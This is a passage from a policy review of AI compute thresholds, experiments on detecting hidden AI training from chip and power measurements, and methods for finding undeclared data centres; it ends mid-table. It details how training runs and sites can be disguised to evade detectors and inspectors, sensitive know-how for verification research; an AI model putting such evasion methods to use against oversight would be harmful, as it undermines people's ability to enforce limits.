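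The ranges in brackets are 90 per cent intervals. The figure of 324 comes from Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). Only 84 of those models were notable and had a compute estimate, so a count of notable models can miss about three-quarters of the models above a threshold far below the frontier. It should miss far fewer when the threshold is near the frontier, because a very expensive model is notable by definition.

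The number of models above the lowest threshold, 10^23 FLOP, has grown quickly. Rahman, Owen and You (2024) found 81 in spring 2024, and another 86 that might have exceeded it, in *Tracking large-scale AI models*. About fourteen months later the total was at least 324, although part of that increase may come from better searching. The number of notable models above 10^24 FLOP grew about two and a half times a year between 2021 and 2023. The number above 10^25 FLOP rose from 4 at the end of 2023 to 24 a year later.

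The first model that Epoch AI estimated at more than 10^26 FLOP was Grok-3, which Elon Musk's xAI released in February 2025. Epoch AI puts it at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP and regards the estimate as fairly precise. That makes it hard to accept Brookings' claim that no existing model had reached California's threshold.

The two forecasts are close on how many models will exceed 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027. Epoch AI expected about 30, and *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts 24. By a year later, the gap widens to 80 for Epoch AI and 47 for *Trends*. Epoch AI's median passes 200 by the start of 2030, but its scenarios range from 61 to 528, depending on how much companies invest, how many notable models they release each year and how many of those are near the frontier. That last factor matters relatively little by 2030, because most models above 10^26 FLOP would be well behind the largest.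 In both forecasts, the number of models added rises each year, but percentage growth slows. For instance, the total above 10^25 FLOP would grow by 71 per cent in 2026 and 41 per cent in 2028.

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* tested its method on the years 2020 to 2023, and every actual total fell within the predicted range. This gives the method only limited support, because the researchers had fitted it to data from the same years. Some of the ranges were also very wide, such as 36 to 128 for an actual total of 54.

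A regulator's workload depends on the number of companies as well as models. Only 12 organisations developed the 33 models above 10^25 on Epoch AI's list, which runs to mid-2025. The list counts a model and its fine-tuned versions as one entry, so DeepSeek-V3 and R1 would share an entry if they were large enough. A law that counted every released version separately would cover many more models.

### How much of the count is guesswork

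Epoch AI rates its estimates for 9 of the 33 models as high-precision, 14 as low-precision and 10 as speculative. It took only the Inflection-2 total directly from a developer's announcement. It estimated the rest from the available evidence, including parameters and tokens, chips and training time, remarks about cost, and test scores.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the companies that matter most to a regulator, are the hardest to assess. They developed 19 of the 33 models, and none of those 19 has a high-precision estimate. Epoch AI gives no number for eight of them, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and includes them because of their performance and their developers' resources.

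Epoch AI can estimate a language model's compute by comparing its test scores with those of models whose compute it knows. When it checked this method by hiding the true figures for some of those models, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, and the error could reach a factor of five. It estimated Qwen-2.5 72B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, at 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the European threshold, but the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, which is below it. Epoch AI used the same method to estimate Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro at 1.6 × 10^25, so with an average error that model's true compute could also be below the threshold.

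The count probably also misses some models above the line. Epoch AI names 22 more that it believes are below 10^25 but that might be above it. If all of them were above, the total would be 55. The European Commission can ask developers for the real figures, but journalists, researchers and rival governments have to work with estimates like these.

### Who is covered needlessly, and who is missed

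A threshold of 10^23 FLOP with no other conditions would cover AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, programs that DeepMind built in 2017 to play the board game Go. It would also cover a model that used 10^24 FLOP to learn weather forecasting or chess. The European guidelines exclude such models because they can't generate language, images or video, or can do only a narrow set of tasks. The MIRI draft has no such general exclusion, so a weather model trained with more than 10^24 FLOP would need special permission.

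In 2024, universities rarely trained models with more than 10^23 FLOP. Of the 81 models above that threshold that Rahman and colleagues found, companies developed 71 on their own, and universities only 2. But anyone could download 38 of the 81, and most of those had taken less than 10^24 FLOP to train. Raising the threshold to 10^24 would have spared small developers but excluded most of the downloadable models, which nobody could recall after release.

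With a threshold of 10^25, a rule based only on the total would cover Inflection-2 from 2023 but miss some stronger models. Inflection-2 is right at the threshold, while DeepSeek's much more capable R1, from January 2025, is well below it at about 4 × 10^24. OpenAI's small reasoning models, o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini, are probably below it too, according to Epoch AI. The Commission could bring such models into the upper tier individually.

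The American threshold of 10^26 has missed more of the leading models. On the mid-2025 list, only Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 have estimates above it, and the estimate for Claude Opus 4 is speculative. The best estimates for GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet are all below the threshold, even though people were using these models for much of the work that worried legislators. The forecasts suggest this gap will close as developers train larger models.

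### A fixed threshold or a moving one

A regulator could instead set the threshold relative to the largest training run so far. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* projects that a threshold at a tenth of the largest run would cover 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, though the 90 per cent intervals run from 6 to 35. A threshold fixed at 10^25 would cover 32 new models in 2026, 40 in 2027 and 48 in 2028. An office with a constant number of staff would find the moving threshold much easier to manage.

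Epoch AI uses both fixed and relative thresholds in its own data. *Data on AI Models* (2025) defines large-scale models by a fixed threshold of 10^23 FLOP, and frontier models as those that were among the ten largest when released. For hardware, Epoch AI at first included clusters with at least 1 per cent of the speed of the largest known cluster, but for those built after 2024 it uses a fixed minimum of 1,000 H100-equivalents.

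The main difficulty with a moving threshold is that one company can relax the rules for nearly everyone else by building a very large cluster, even though the other companies' models are no safer. Before Grok-3's release, the highest numerical estimate on the list was 5 × 10^25 FLOP, for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, so a threshold at a tenth of the largest run would have been 5 × 10^24. Grok-3 would have raised it to 4.6 × 10^25, which only 6 of the 25 models with numerical estimates reach. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B fall below it.

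Existing models can stay covered by the rules when this happens. Under the version in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a regulator could fix the threshold at the start of each three-month period and apply it only to models trained during that period. But a new model as large as GPT-4o would still fall outside the rules. The regulator would also need to know the size of the largest training run, which its developer may not have published, and other developers would need to know it before they began training.

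A threshold tied to the largest model trained so far would work badly for a ban. Once the ban stopped anyone from training a larger model, the threshold would stop rising, while better methods would keep making the permitted models more capable.

A May 2024 draft of SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor later vetoed, covered any model likely to perform as well on common tests as one trained in 2024 with more than 10^26 operations. As training methods improved, the law would have covered models trained with fewer operations. Developers would have had to predict their models' test scores before training, which is much harder than estimating the number of operations. Legislators dropped the wording from the final bill.

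## Experiments on recognising hidden AI training

Most of these thresholds apply to training, so whoever enforces them has to know when a chip is training a model. The same H100 can train a model, answer customers' questions and simulate the weather on the same day. Rahman and Tajdari point out in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) that a register of chips and their locations wouldn't show which of these a chip was doing.

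The MIRI draft depends more than any existing law on the difference between training a model and running one. Under the draft, the owner of a declared site could run existing models but could not train a new one above 10^24 FLOP. Inspectors would therefore need some form of workload classification, which means working out from measurements what a chip is doing.

### Logged snapshots

In an early proposal, *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit suggested that each chip's built-in software should occasionally log a fingerprint, or hash, of the parameters in its memory. This is a short code from which the parameters can't be recovered. Developers would keep the data, code and intermediate copies of the model from every training run. An inspector would collect the logs from a sample of chips, ask the developer which run each fingerprint came from, and repeat parts of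 that run to check the answer. A fingerprint that the developer couldn't explain would point to a hidden run.

These records would also show the inspector how large a run was. But the chips would need monitoring software that their owners could not alter, and *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports that such software still doesn't exist. Most experiments in 2026 looked instead for physical signs of training, which are harder to suppress.

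### Readings from the chip

As a rule of thumb, training takes three times as many operations per token as inference, and therefore much more energy. Rahman and Tajdari tested whether differences like this show up in nine readings NVIDIA chips already provide, including power draw, temperature, memory use and clock speed. The readings contain nothing about a customer's data or parameters, and collecting them once a second doesn't slow the chip. Rahman works at MIRI, whose draft treaty would need a classifier that distinguishes training from inference.

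The researchers recorded 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to servers with eight B200s. Of these, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, such as physics simulation, video processing and cryptocurrency mining. They fitted a random forest of 400 decision trees that vote on whether a chip is training. It correctly classified 98.2 per cent of the runs left out of the fitting. It recognised 98.9 per cent of the training runs and wrongly flagged 3.1 per cent of the other runs as training.

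When Rahman and Tajdari fitted the classifier to eight GPU models and tested it on the ninth, accuracy was above 99 per cent whichever model they left out. But a classifier fitted only to a consumer chip was often wrong more than half the time on data-centre chips, so a regulator would need to fit it to recordings from a range of hardware.

Rahman and Tajdari deliberately disguised 421 of the training runs. Over five rounds they acted as both evader and detector, designing disguises that exploited the classifier's weaknesses and then refitting it to the results. The classifier caught every example of a disguise it had been fitted to, and an average of 92 per cent under disguises it had not. In the last round, the evader could study the classifier's inner workings, and up to 94 per cent of this training escaped detection at first. Even after the classifier was refitted to similar disguises,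 it caught only 43 to 87 per cent of the training under a new one.

An inspector would usually face a disguise that was new to the classifier, because an operator who invents one has no reason to supply examples. The classifier did much better on training spread over several GPUs, which is how developers train large models. It caught at least 99.6 per cent of that training, whether or not the disguise was new.

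The method assumes that the readings are genuine. A cloud customer can't normally alter what the provider's machines report, so a provider could use the method on its customers now. But an owner hiding work from a regulator could report false numbers. To prevent this, Rahman and Tajdari would require tamper-proof counters, signed transmission of the readings, and proof that the monitoring software is the original. Shavit's proposal needed much the same protections.

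### Measuring the current from outside

Using the inspector's own sensor avoids some of this problem. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of one NVIDIA H200 and measured the current 10 million times a second. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 other activities. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy on models not used to fit it. The clearest sign of training came when the chip updated the parameters in each step. Memory speed probably limits that part of the work, so the chip draws less power.

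Gargiulo and Kulp then tried four ways of disguising training, testing each on a classifier fitted only to the other three. The classifier caught at least 99 per cent of the training under three of the disguises, but only 48 to 88 per cent under the fourth, depending on the language model. An extra rule raised that to at least 98 per cent, but they wrote the rule with that disguise in mind, so the higher figure is weak evidence of how well the classifier would detect a new one. The disguises reduced training speed by 28 to 69 per cent. At the upper end, a one-month training run would take more than three months.

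*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tests a detector that needs no examples of training. The operator declares what a chip will run, and the inspector records the current while the chip does that work. The detector then raises an alarm if the current later looks different. On one H200, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

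That false-alarm figure comes mostly from idle time. The chip ran a model for less than half an hour of the 8.8 hours, so the data cannot rule out six false alarms an hour during inference. The model had only 168 million parameters, and Kimpson did not test the disguise that had worked best in the earlier studies. The detector also cannot tell training from other undeclared calculations. When the chip did undeclared calculations unrelated to AI, the alarm was on 99.8 per cent of the time.

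The method depends on a good recording of the permitted work. With one flawed recording, the detector missed all 188 episodes and raised no false alarms, so an inspector would have had no reason to doubt it. Kimpson recommends that inspectors witness the recordings, spread them over several sessions, and test the detector with their own training runs.

Kimpson also applied Gargiulo and Kulp's published classifiers to the new recordings. One labelled every sample of a model reading users' prompts as training, although this is ordinary inference. The other rarely made that mistake but completely missed one of the hidden training runs. Both experiments used the same type of chip, hosted by the same company, though with somewhat different measuring equipment. Since results can differ this much between such similar experiments, 97 per cent accuracy in one of them is a poor guide to how well a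 classifier would work in an unfamiliar data centre.

### One meter for a whole building

In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) examined whether a single meter on a facility's power supply might be enough to detect training, since a regulator would struggle to attach a probe to each of 100,000 chips. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together, pause to exchange results and start again roughly once a second, so the power draw rises and falls in the same rhythm. Ordinary inference has no shared rhythm because requests arrive and finish at different times.

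The rhythm of training drifts as chips overheat or network links slow down, so the detector has to follow it. It divides five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping pieces of 16 seconds each and measures how strongly the power oscillates at each frequency. It then looks for the path through these frequencies that gives the highest score:

score = (sum of L − number of steps) ÷ 36

L is the logarithm of the oscillation's strength at the chosen frequency, relative to the median strength in the same piece. The number of steps is how far the path moves from one piece to the next, in units of a sixteenth of a cycle per second. A slowly drifting rhythm keeps L high with few steps. In random noise, the path can reach high values of L only by jumping about, which lowers the score.

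Kimpson and colleagues set the alarm to go off in 1 per cent of five-minute periods when the site's main job was inference. At that setting, the detector caught at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs, provided the meter took at least two readings a second and averaged each over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, the detection rate fell to 33 per cent.

The researchers simulated all the power traces, because companies keep measurements from whole facilities private. Their model of training follows published data from real data centres, but their model of inference is their own and hasn't been checked against real measurements. The lack of checking weakens the false-alarm figure most, because that figure depends entirely on what permitted work looks like.

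They also simulated eight ways of concealing training and measured some of the overhead on a real A100. Most barely reduced detection, but the strongest hid training in 73 per cent of the five-minute periods. A real run lasts much longer than five minutes, so the inspector can combine evidence from many periods. After a simulated day, a combined test had caught 87 per cent of the runs using the strongest method, at a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent per run. Nearly all of the other 13 per cent would have escaped detection however long the inspector watched.

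In tests on a model with 30 million parameters, disguising the training meant the developer needed 93 per cent more computing to reach the same loss, or 81 per cent more after adjusting the training settings. Nobody knows whether the increase would be similar for a model thousands of times larger. Even if it were, a government that badly wanted the model might well accept it. Better training methods would also offset a 93 per cent increase in about seven months (ln 1.93 ÷ ln 3 years) if efficiency improves 3× a year.

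### Telling a small run from a large one

A repeating pattern in a site's power supply suggests that the site is training something, but it doesn't show how much computing the run has used. Permitted fine-tuning of small models could set off the same alarm as a forbidden run.

An inspector could try to work out the size from the energy used:

energy = operations × energy per operation + overhead

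Measurements in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* show that power readings are a poor guide to how much computation a chip has done, because the energy used per operation varies widely. On an A100, it ranged from 0.8 to 19.5 trillionths of a joule, depending mainly on the number format, and it varied twofold even within the 16-bit format.

Kimpson and colleagues calculated how much computing someone could hide from a meter, as a share of the most the machine could do in the declared number format. If the inspector knew only the energy used and the declared work, including its format, the upper limit was 1.16. The share can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a faster format. In a test, they hid work equal to 0.41 of the machine's capacity.

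The table shows how the upper limit falls as the inspector learns or assumes more. Its last column applies the A100 shares to 10,000 H100s running for 30 days, which could perform 2.6 × 10^25 operations at full 16-bit speed. That column is only illustrative because nobody has yet worked out the limit for many chips together.

| What the inspector knows or assumes | Upper limit on hidden work, as a share of capacity | Operations hidden on 10,000 H100s in 30 days |
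|---|---|---|
| Energy used, declared work and its number format | 1.16 | 3.0 × 10^25 |
| Also the energy cost of the declared work, from repeating it on other machines | 0.34 | 8.7 × 10^24 |
| Also that hidden work costs at least as much energy as a typical language-model calculation | 0.071 | 1.8 × 10^24 |
| Also that the chips are never cold and idle | 0.059 | 1.5 × 10^24 |

Even if every assumption holds, the site could hide 1.5 times the total at which the MIRI draft bans training. The second row already requires the inspector to know the chips' clock speed, which no method ready for use can determine from outside. Without that knowledge, the limit stays at about 1.

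### Recording what goes in and out

An inspector could also check the declared work itself. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed a device for the cables that connect a cluster to the outside world. It would fingerprint all the data passing through and send the inspector only the fingerprints, while the owner stored the data. The inspector could later pick some fingerprints and require the owner to send the matching data to a secure facility, where both sides would rerun the declared work and check whether it gave the same output.

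The inspector would not need to check everything. If a fraction p of the records is false, the chance of finding at least one false record in k random checks is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 random checks have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false record, regardless of how many records the site produces. The design also does not need a processor that both sides trust, which could matter a great deal between the United States and China. Passive splitters in the optical cables would let each side watch the signals and check the other's equipment.

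Cankaya and colleagues have published a specification, not test results. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. The device would not prevent secret training inside the cluster, but it would make it hard to get the resulting model out unnoticed. It would work only if inspectors could make sure that the building had no other connections. Repeating AI calculations exactly is also still difficult.

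### False alarms among 10,000 clusters

The error rates in these experiments look small, but forbidden training would presumably be rare. To illustrate the problem with invented numbers, suppose that inspectors monitor 10,000 clusters, five of which are running forbidden training. The detector catches 80 per cent of forbidden runs and wrongly flags 1 per cent of innocent clusters.

- True alarms: 5 × 0.8 = 4
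- False alarms: 9,995 × 0.01 ≈ 100

About 96 per cent of the alarms are false, even though the detector is right about 99 per cent of clusters. The result depends heavily on the false-alarm rate:

| False-alarm rate per cluster | False alarms | True alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 300 | 4 | 1% |
| 1% | 100 | 4 | 4% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 4 | 29% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 4 | 80% |

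In Rahman and Tajdari's experiment, 97 per cent of the alarms were correct, partly because most of the runs were training. With the same error rates, fewer than 2 per cent of alarms would be correct among these 10,000 clusters.

The period that a false-alarm rate covers matters too. A rate of 1 per cent for every five minutes means almost three false alarms per cluster each day, or nearly 29,000 across all 10,000 clusters. The combined test in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* avoids this build-up because its rate of 0.1 per cent covers the whole monitoring period, however long. In 2,000 simulated days without a main training run, it raised three false alarms. But the guarantee on that rate assumes that errors in different five-minute periods are independent, which may not be true at a real site.

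Repeating a test won't clear a site whose normal work resembles training, because the same innocent customers would be flagged each time. In further simulations by the same researchers, their classifiers labelled a non-AI program with a regular cycle as training at least 97 per cent of the time, and did the same with inference requests that arrived in regular pulses. An inspector would need other evidence, such as a visit or a check of the site's records. A hundred such visits would be a reasonable workload for an international inspectorate, but an alarm that is wrong 25 times for each time it is right could not justify a fine or an airstrike.

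### From the laboratory to a rule

None of these researchers monitored a whole working data centre. The largest machines in Rahman and Tajdari's tests had eight GPUs, and the other physical measurements came from single chips. A large site may be easier to monitor in one respect, because the power draw of large synchronised runs falls by about 30 per cent during each pause, whereas the rhythm of training changed the draw of a single A100 by only about 0.4 per cent. But a commercial data centre also has many customers, several kinds of chip and workloads that change from week to week.

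The studies also omit reinforcement learning as a separate category from their lists of training runs, which do include ordinary training and fine-tuning. Much of reinforcement learning is inference, which made up 20 of every 26 operations in the earlier example. A classifier might correctly label most of that work as inference and still miss that the model was being trained.

The results best support a rule that cloud providers apply to their own customers. The provider can trust its readings, most customers have little reason to accept a large loss of speed to hide training, and the provider can respond to an alarm by questioning the customer rather than imposing a penalty. A rule that permits inference and forbids training would be much harder to enforce against a state that owns the hardware and wants to deceive inspectors.

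A rule could instead forbid any work the owner had not declared. Kimpson's detector suits such a rule because it doesn't have to recognise training. The detector might work at a site that runs a few fixed models, but a commercial cloud would need a new recording whenever a customer brought a different kind of program. The rule would also forbid undeclared work other than AI training, such as weather forecasting.

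These experiments give much less support to a rule that permits small training runs and forbids large ones. Meters could help an inspector decide where to look, but they can't show whether a run stopped at 9 × 10^23 FLOP or went on to 2 × 10^24. For that, the inspector would need training records and a way to repeat parts of the training. All of these methods require equipment at the site, so they can't help with a data centre that nobody has declared or found.

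## Searching for undeclared data centres

If a treaty required owners to declare their hardware, most would probably comply, but somebody would have to look for the sites of those who did not.

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), of the Dutch non-profit Existential Risk Observatory, split the policing of a hardware limit into three jobs. Inspectors must check what known sites are doing, make sure newly made chips go to known sites, and find any site above the limit that its owner has hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for AI agreements or their verification and found far more ideas for watching known sites than for finding hidden ones. Two of the eight, including the one by Al Ramiah and colleagues, name no method of finding hidden sites.

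Koopmanschap and Barten expect that if governments keep lowering a hardware limit, searches for hidden data centres will fail before efforts to police known sites or track new chips do. At a known site, inspectors can cut the power as a last resort, whether it has 100,000 chips or 100. New chips are fairly easy to track because few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the most advanced processors, and only three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need. But a hidden site has to be found first, which is hard when it is small because outsiders can detect very few signs of it. For each search method, Koopmanschap and Barten look for an enforcement breaking point, the size of facility below which the method stops working.

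If governments tracked every new chip, they would need to search only for chips sold before the agreement began. Any hidden stock of those older chips could not grow, and would shrink as they wore out.

### What each method observes

| Method | What it observes | Who has to cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite photographs | Buildings, cooling equipment, generators, construction work | Nobody |
| Thermal images | Waste heat, which suggests that a site is running | Nobody for satellites; the country concerned for drones |
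| Aircraft and drones | The outside of a building, in finer detail and from the side | The country concerned, which controls its airspace |
| Power records | Large and unusually steady demand | Electricity companies |
| Sales and ownership records | Who bought how many chips | Chip makers, resellers and buyers |
| Vibration and sound sensors | Fans, compressors and transformers | Whoever controls the land or water nearby |
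| Inspections | The chips themselves | The owner and the government |
| Informants and interviews | What people at the site know | The informants, and usually the government for interviews |

Monitoring internet traffic is less useful for finding a hidden training run than for noticing a rogue agent in the cloud. Training sends enormous amounts of data between chips, but that data stays inside the site. The operator could even disconnect the training network from the internet.

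### Why size matters

Almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, and the equipment that removes the heat is usually outdoors. Koopmanschap and Barten base their breaking points for satellite detection mainly on this equipment.

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts, but its building can be as small as 2,000 square metres, about the size of a supermarket. It typically needs rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which are economic only above roughly 5 to 10 megawatts. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but only 3 per cent of smaller ones do. A row of tall towers beside such a small building therefore looks unusual from above.

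At 1,000 H100-equivalents, or about 1 megawatt, designers tend to use air-cooled chillers, which are long boxes that sit on the roof or on a concrete pad. Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets have them too. At 100 H100-equivalents, the facility fits into a 12-metre container. Two to six indoor cooling units connected to outdoor condensers are enough, and 43 per cent of American commercial buildings have comparable equipment. Sharper images don't help much at this size, because the cooling equipment looks like ordinary air conditioning.

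| H100-equivalents | Rough power draw | If nobody is hiding the site | If somebody is | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Mostly detectable | Hard to hide, but possible | 2.8 hours |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Mostly detectable | A hidden site cannot be ruled out | 28 hours |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Much harder to detect | Harder still | 12 days |
| 100 | 100 kW | No distinctive sign outside | No distinctive sign outside | 117 days |

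The last column uses the MIRI draft's assumptions of 8-bit arithmetic and 50 per cent utilisation. A site with 1,000 chips is already hard to find, yet it could do enough training in under two weeks to break that draft's ban.

Power records become less useful in much the same way. A data centre draws a lot of power almost constantly, while a typical office uses much less at night. But smelters, chip factories, paper mills and bitcoin mines also run around the clock. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, an average of 75 megawatts each.

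The number of places to check grows quickly as the limit falls. Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim estimated in 2023 that the world had 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, with 70 per cent confidence, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. The count for the larger sites is probably too low, because it omits some company-owned and Chinese facilities. An inspectorate that visited ten sites a day would need less than five months to check 1,325 sites, but about eight years to check 30,000. These estimates cover only buildings already classed as data centres. At the 0.1-megawatt limit, the search would also have to consider ordinary businesses with refrigeration or telephone equipment, of which the United States has millions.

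### How good the evidence for 10,000 is

The figure of 10,000 is based largely on one open-source experiment. Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, published software in 2025 that classifies satellite images of buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the software recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed all four below that size.

The four sites the software missed drew 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. The sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the size below which the software fails could be anywhere in that range, equivalent to about 3,000 to 10,000 H100s. Four misses are weak evidence that small sites are undetectable. If the software had an even chance of recognising each one, it would miss all four one time in 16.

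Koopmanschap and Barten don't give the software's false-alarm rate, which would matter at least as much in a nationwide search. If it wrongly flagged one building in a thousand, a search of a million buildings would produce 1,000 false leads.

The experiment demonstrates that detection is possible at 10,000 chips, but the paper doesn't claim that it is impossible below that. More effort might reveal smaller sites, and intelligence agencies may have secret methods.

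The figure will also probably get worse, because satellites detect the effects of power use and newer chips do more computing per watt. A site filled with B200s instead of H100s could fit roughly 16,000 H100-equivalents into the same 10 megawatts.

### What outsiders have found so far

The most thorough public search is by Epoch AI, whose database Koopmanschap and Barten also use. They report that Epoch AI had located sites containing 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the database covered 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity by 3 December 2026, with a 90 per cent interval of 30 to 79 per cent. Because the first percentage is a share of chips and the second a share of capacity, the improvement may be smaller or larger than it looks.

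Progress has been slower recently. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put coverage at 44 per cent with 86 sites in September 2026. By late November Epoch AI had 96 sites, but coverage had risen by only two percentage points, probably in part because the world's total was growing too. Epoch AI concentrates on large sites that opened in 2024 or later, so the missing half isn't necessarily hidden. It warns that the many sites below 100 megawatts could add up to a lot of computing.

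Epoch AI usually learns of a data centre from company announcements, news reports, other databases or social media, and then looks for it. For example, its researchers learned from The New York Times that Amazon had data centres in Mississippi. They then searched images of Madison County, noticed a large area of cleared land, and recognised the buildings because they resembled an Amazon site in Indiana. They confirm sites by looking for cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, and they read building and air-quality permits.

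The 46 per cent figure mostly measures how well outsiders can study sites that have been mentioned publicly. It is much weaker evidence of how well they can find undeclared ones, because a government hiding a data centre would not announce it, let a newspaper report it or publish its permits.

Amazon's standard data centre is an exception to the rule about visible cooling, according to Epoch AI. It has no obvious fans outside, yet it can house tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips generate more heat in less space. For now, though, an ordinary commercial building can hold a very large cluster without the clearest outward sign of one, even when its owner, like Amazon, isn't trying to hide it.

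Once the researchers have found a site, they estimate its power from the number and size of its cooling units. At Google's data centre in Omaha, they estimated 210.5 megawatts of cooling capacity from seven cooling towers, almost exactly the figure in a permit. At Microsoft's site in Wisconsin, they mistook another kind of cooler for towers and got 1.5 gigawatts, an unrealistic figure for the building. They expect about 80 per cent of their power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure. A site they put at 12 megawatts could easily draw 9 or 16, so images are of little use for deciding whether a site just exceeds a limit.

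Outsiders can do this in China too, at least for a big site. Epoch AI estimated that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia had 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee. That works out at about 78,000 H100-equivalents, nearly eight times the size at which satellite detection breaks down.

### Tracing chips to their owners

Researchers can also look for undeclared data centres by tracing the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has attributed 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to particular companies. Of the other 4.5 million, about 1.1 million belong to Chinese customers as a group and 3.4 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for.

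A million chips would be enough for 100 sites of 10,000 chips each, or almost 59,000 clusters of 17. Under the MIRI draft, 17 is the smallest number of H100s that an owner would have to declare.

According to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the ownership estimates, the researchers divided NVIDIA's sales among its customers. They did not follow individual chips, so "traced" is a strong word for what they did. NVIDIA has disclosed that its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI used analysts' estimates and the companies' capital spending to work out each one's share, assigning Microsoft about 21 per cent, for instance.

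This is a sensible way to estimate who controls the world's AI computing, and the market's concentration makes it easier. Five American companies owned 71 per cent of the total at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. But the estimates wouldn't change if one of those companies sold 5,000 chips without disclosing it. An error of 1 per cent in the 15.7 million would be 157,000 chips.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* makes clear that the estimates also leave out chips smuggled into China and don't cover where chips are. Koopmanschap and Barten treat the million or so unaccounted-for chips as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. That bound is reasonable for a criminal or a rogue company, which would have to get its chips from among those unaccounted for. It doesn't hold for a government, which could order a well-known company to move chips from a declared site to a secret one while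 every chip still had a known owner.

### Sites built to be hidden

Koopmanschap and Barten say that deliberate concealment needs more study. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines an extreme case, in which a state tries to hide 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed. Companies have already put small data centres in the sea. Microsoft ran 864 servers off Orkney in Scotland for two years, and a Chinese company operates commercial underwater data centres off Hainan.

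A cluster of 100,000 would draw 150 to 200 megawatts and need 75 to 100 sealed pods. All that heat would go into the water, so a satellite might notice a warm patch. Teague and colleagues estimated how much the water would warm:

temperature rise = heat ÷ (heat capacity of water × current speed × width of site × depth of mixing)

If a site 100 metres wide releases 200 megawatts of heat and the heat mixes through the top 10 metres of water, a current of 0.17 metres per second is enough to keep the temperature rise to 0.3 °C. Sea surface temperature naturally varies by at least that much, and most coastal currents are faster, so a satellite probably wouldn't detect the site. In a calm lake the rise could reach 0.7 to 2.4 °C, which would be easier to detect.

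Listening for the site would be difficult too. Its transformers would hum at 100 or 120 hertz, depending on the local power supply, and a floating sensor could detect the hum from perhaps 5 to 20 kilometres away. Most of that range lies inside the 22 kilometres of sea that a coastal state controls. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations hum at the same frequencies, so the listener would also have to show that the noise came from a data centre.

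Building and repairing the site would be much harder to hide. Only about 60 ships in the world can lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay the power cables the site would need. Large training runs also break down often. When Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s, unexpected faults interrupted it 419 times in 54 days. Software can often restart a run on spare machines, but technicians have to clean or replace faulty network parts by hand, and on the seabed they would have to raise the pod first. The operator would therefore need either frequent visits by ship or many spares.

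Teague and colleagues conclude that a government would find it easier to put the chips in a mine or an ordinary industrial building. Lorries could deliver the equipment, and nobody would wonder why staff came and went. They did not analyse detection on land in the same detail, so this is a judgement about relative difficulty.

A site on land could also generate its own electricity to stay out of the power company's records, though generators and fuel deliveries can attract attention. Seismic sensors might detect the vibration of underground machinery, but they would have to be placed nearby, so they are useful for checking a suspicious mine rather than for finding one. The operator could also mount the machines on dampers to reduce the vibration.

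### The 625-fold gap

Satellites can reliably find undisguised sites down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which is 625 times the MIRI draft's limit of 16. Clymer's sample allows for a reliable detection threshold as low as about 3,200 H100-equivalents, but even that would be 200 times the limit.

Other proposals set limits closer to what a search could find. Koopmanschap and Barten list the speed limits in two of them, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues and by the physicist Anthony Aguirre. The table converts these limits, and the one in Biden's revoked order, into numbers of H100s at 16-bit precision.

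| Rule | Threshold in H100s | Compared with 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues, declaration | More than 16 | 625 times lower |
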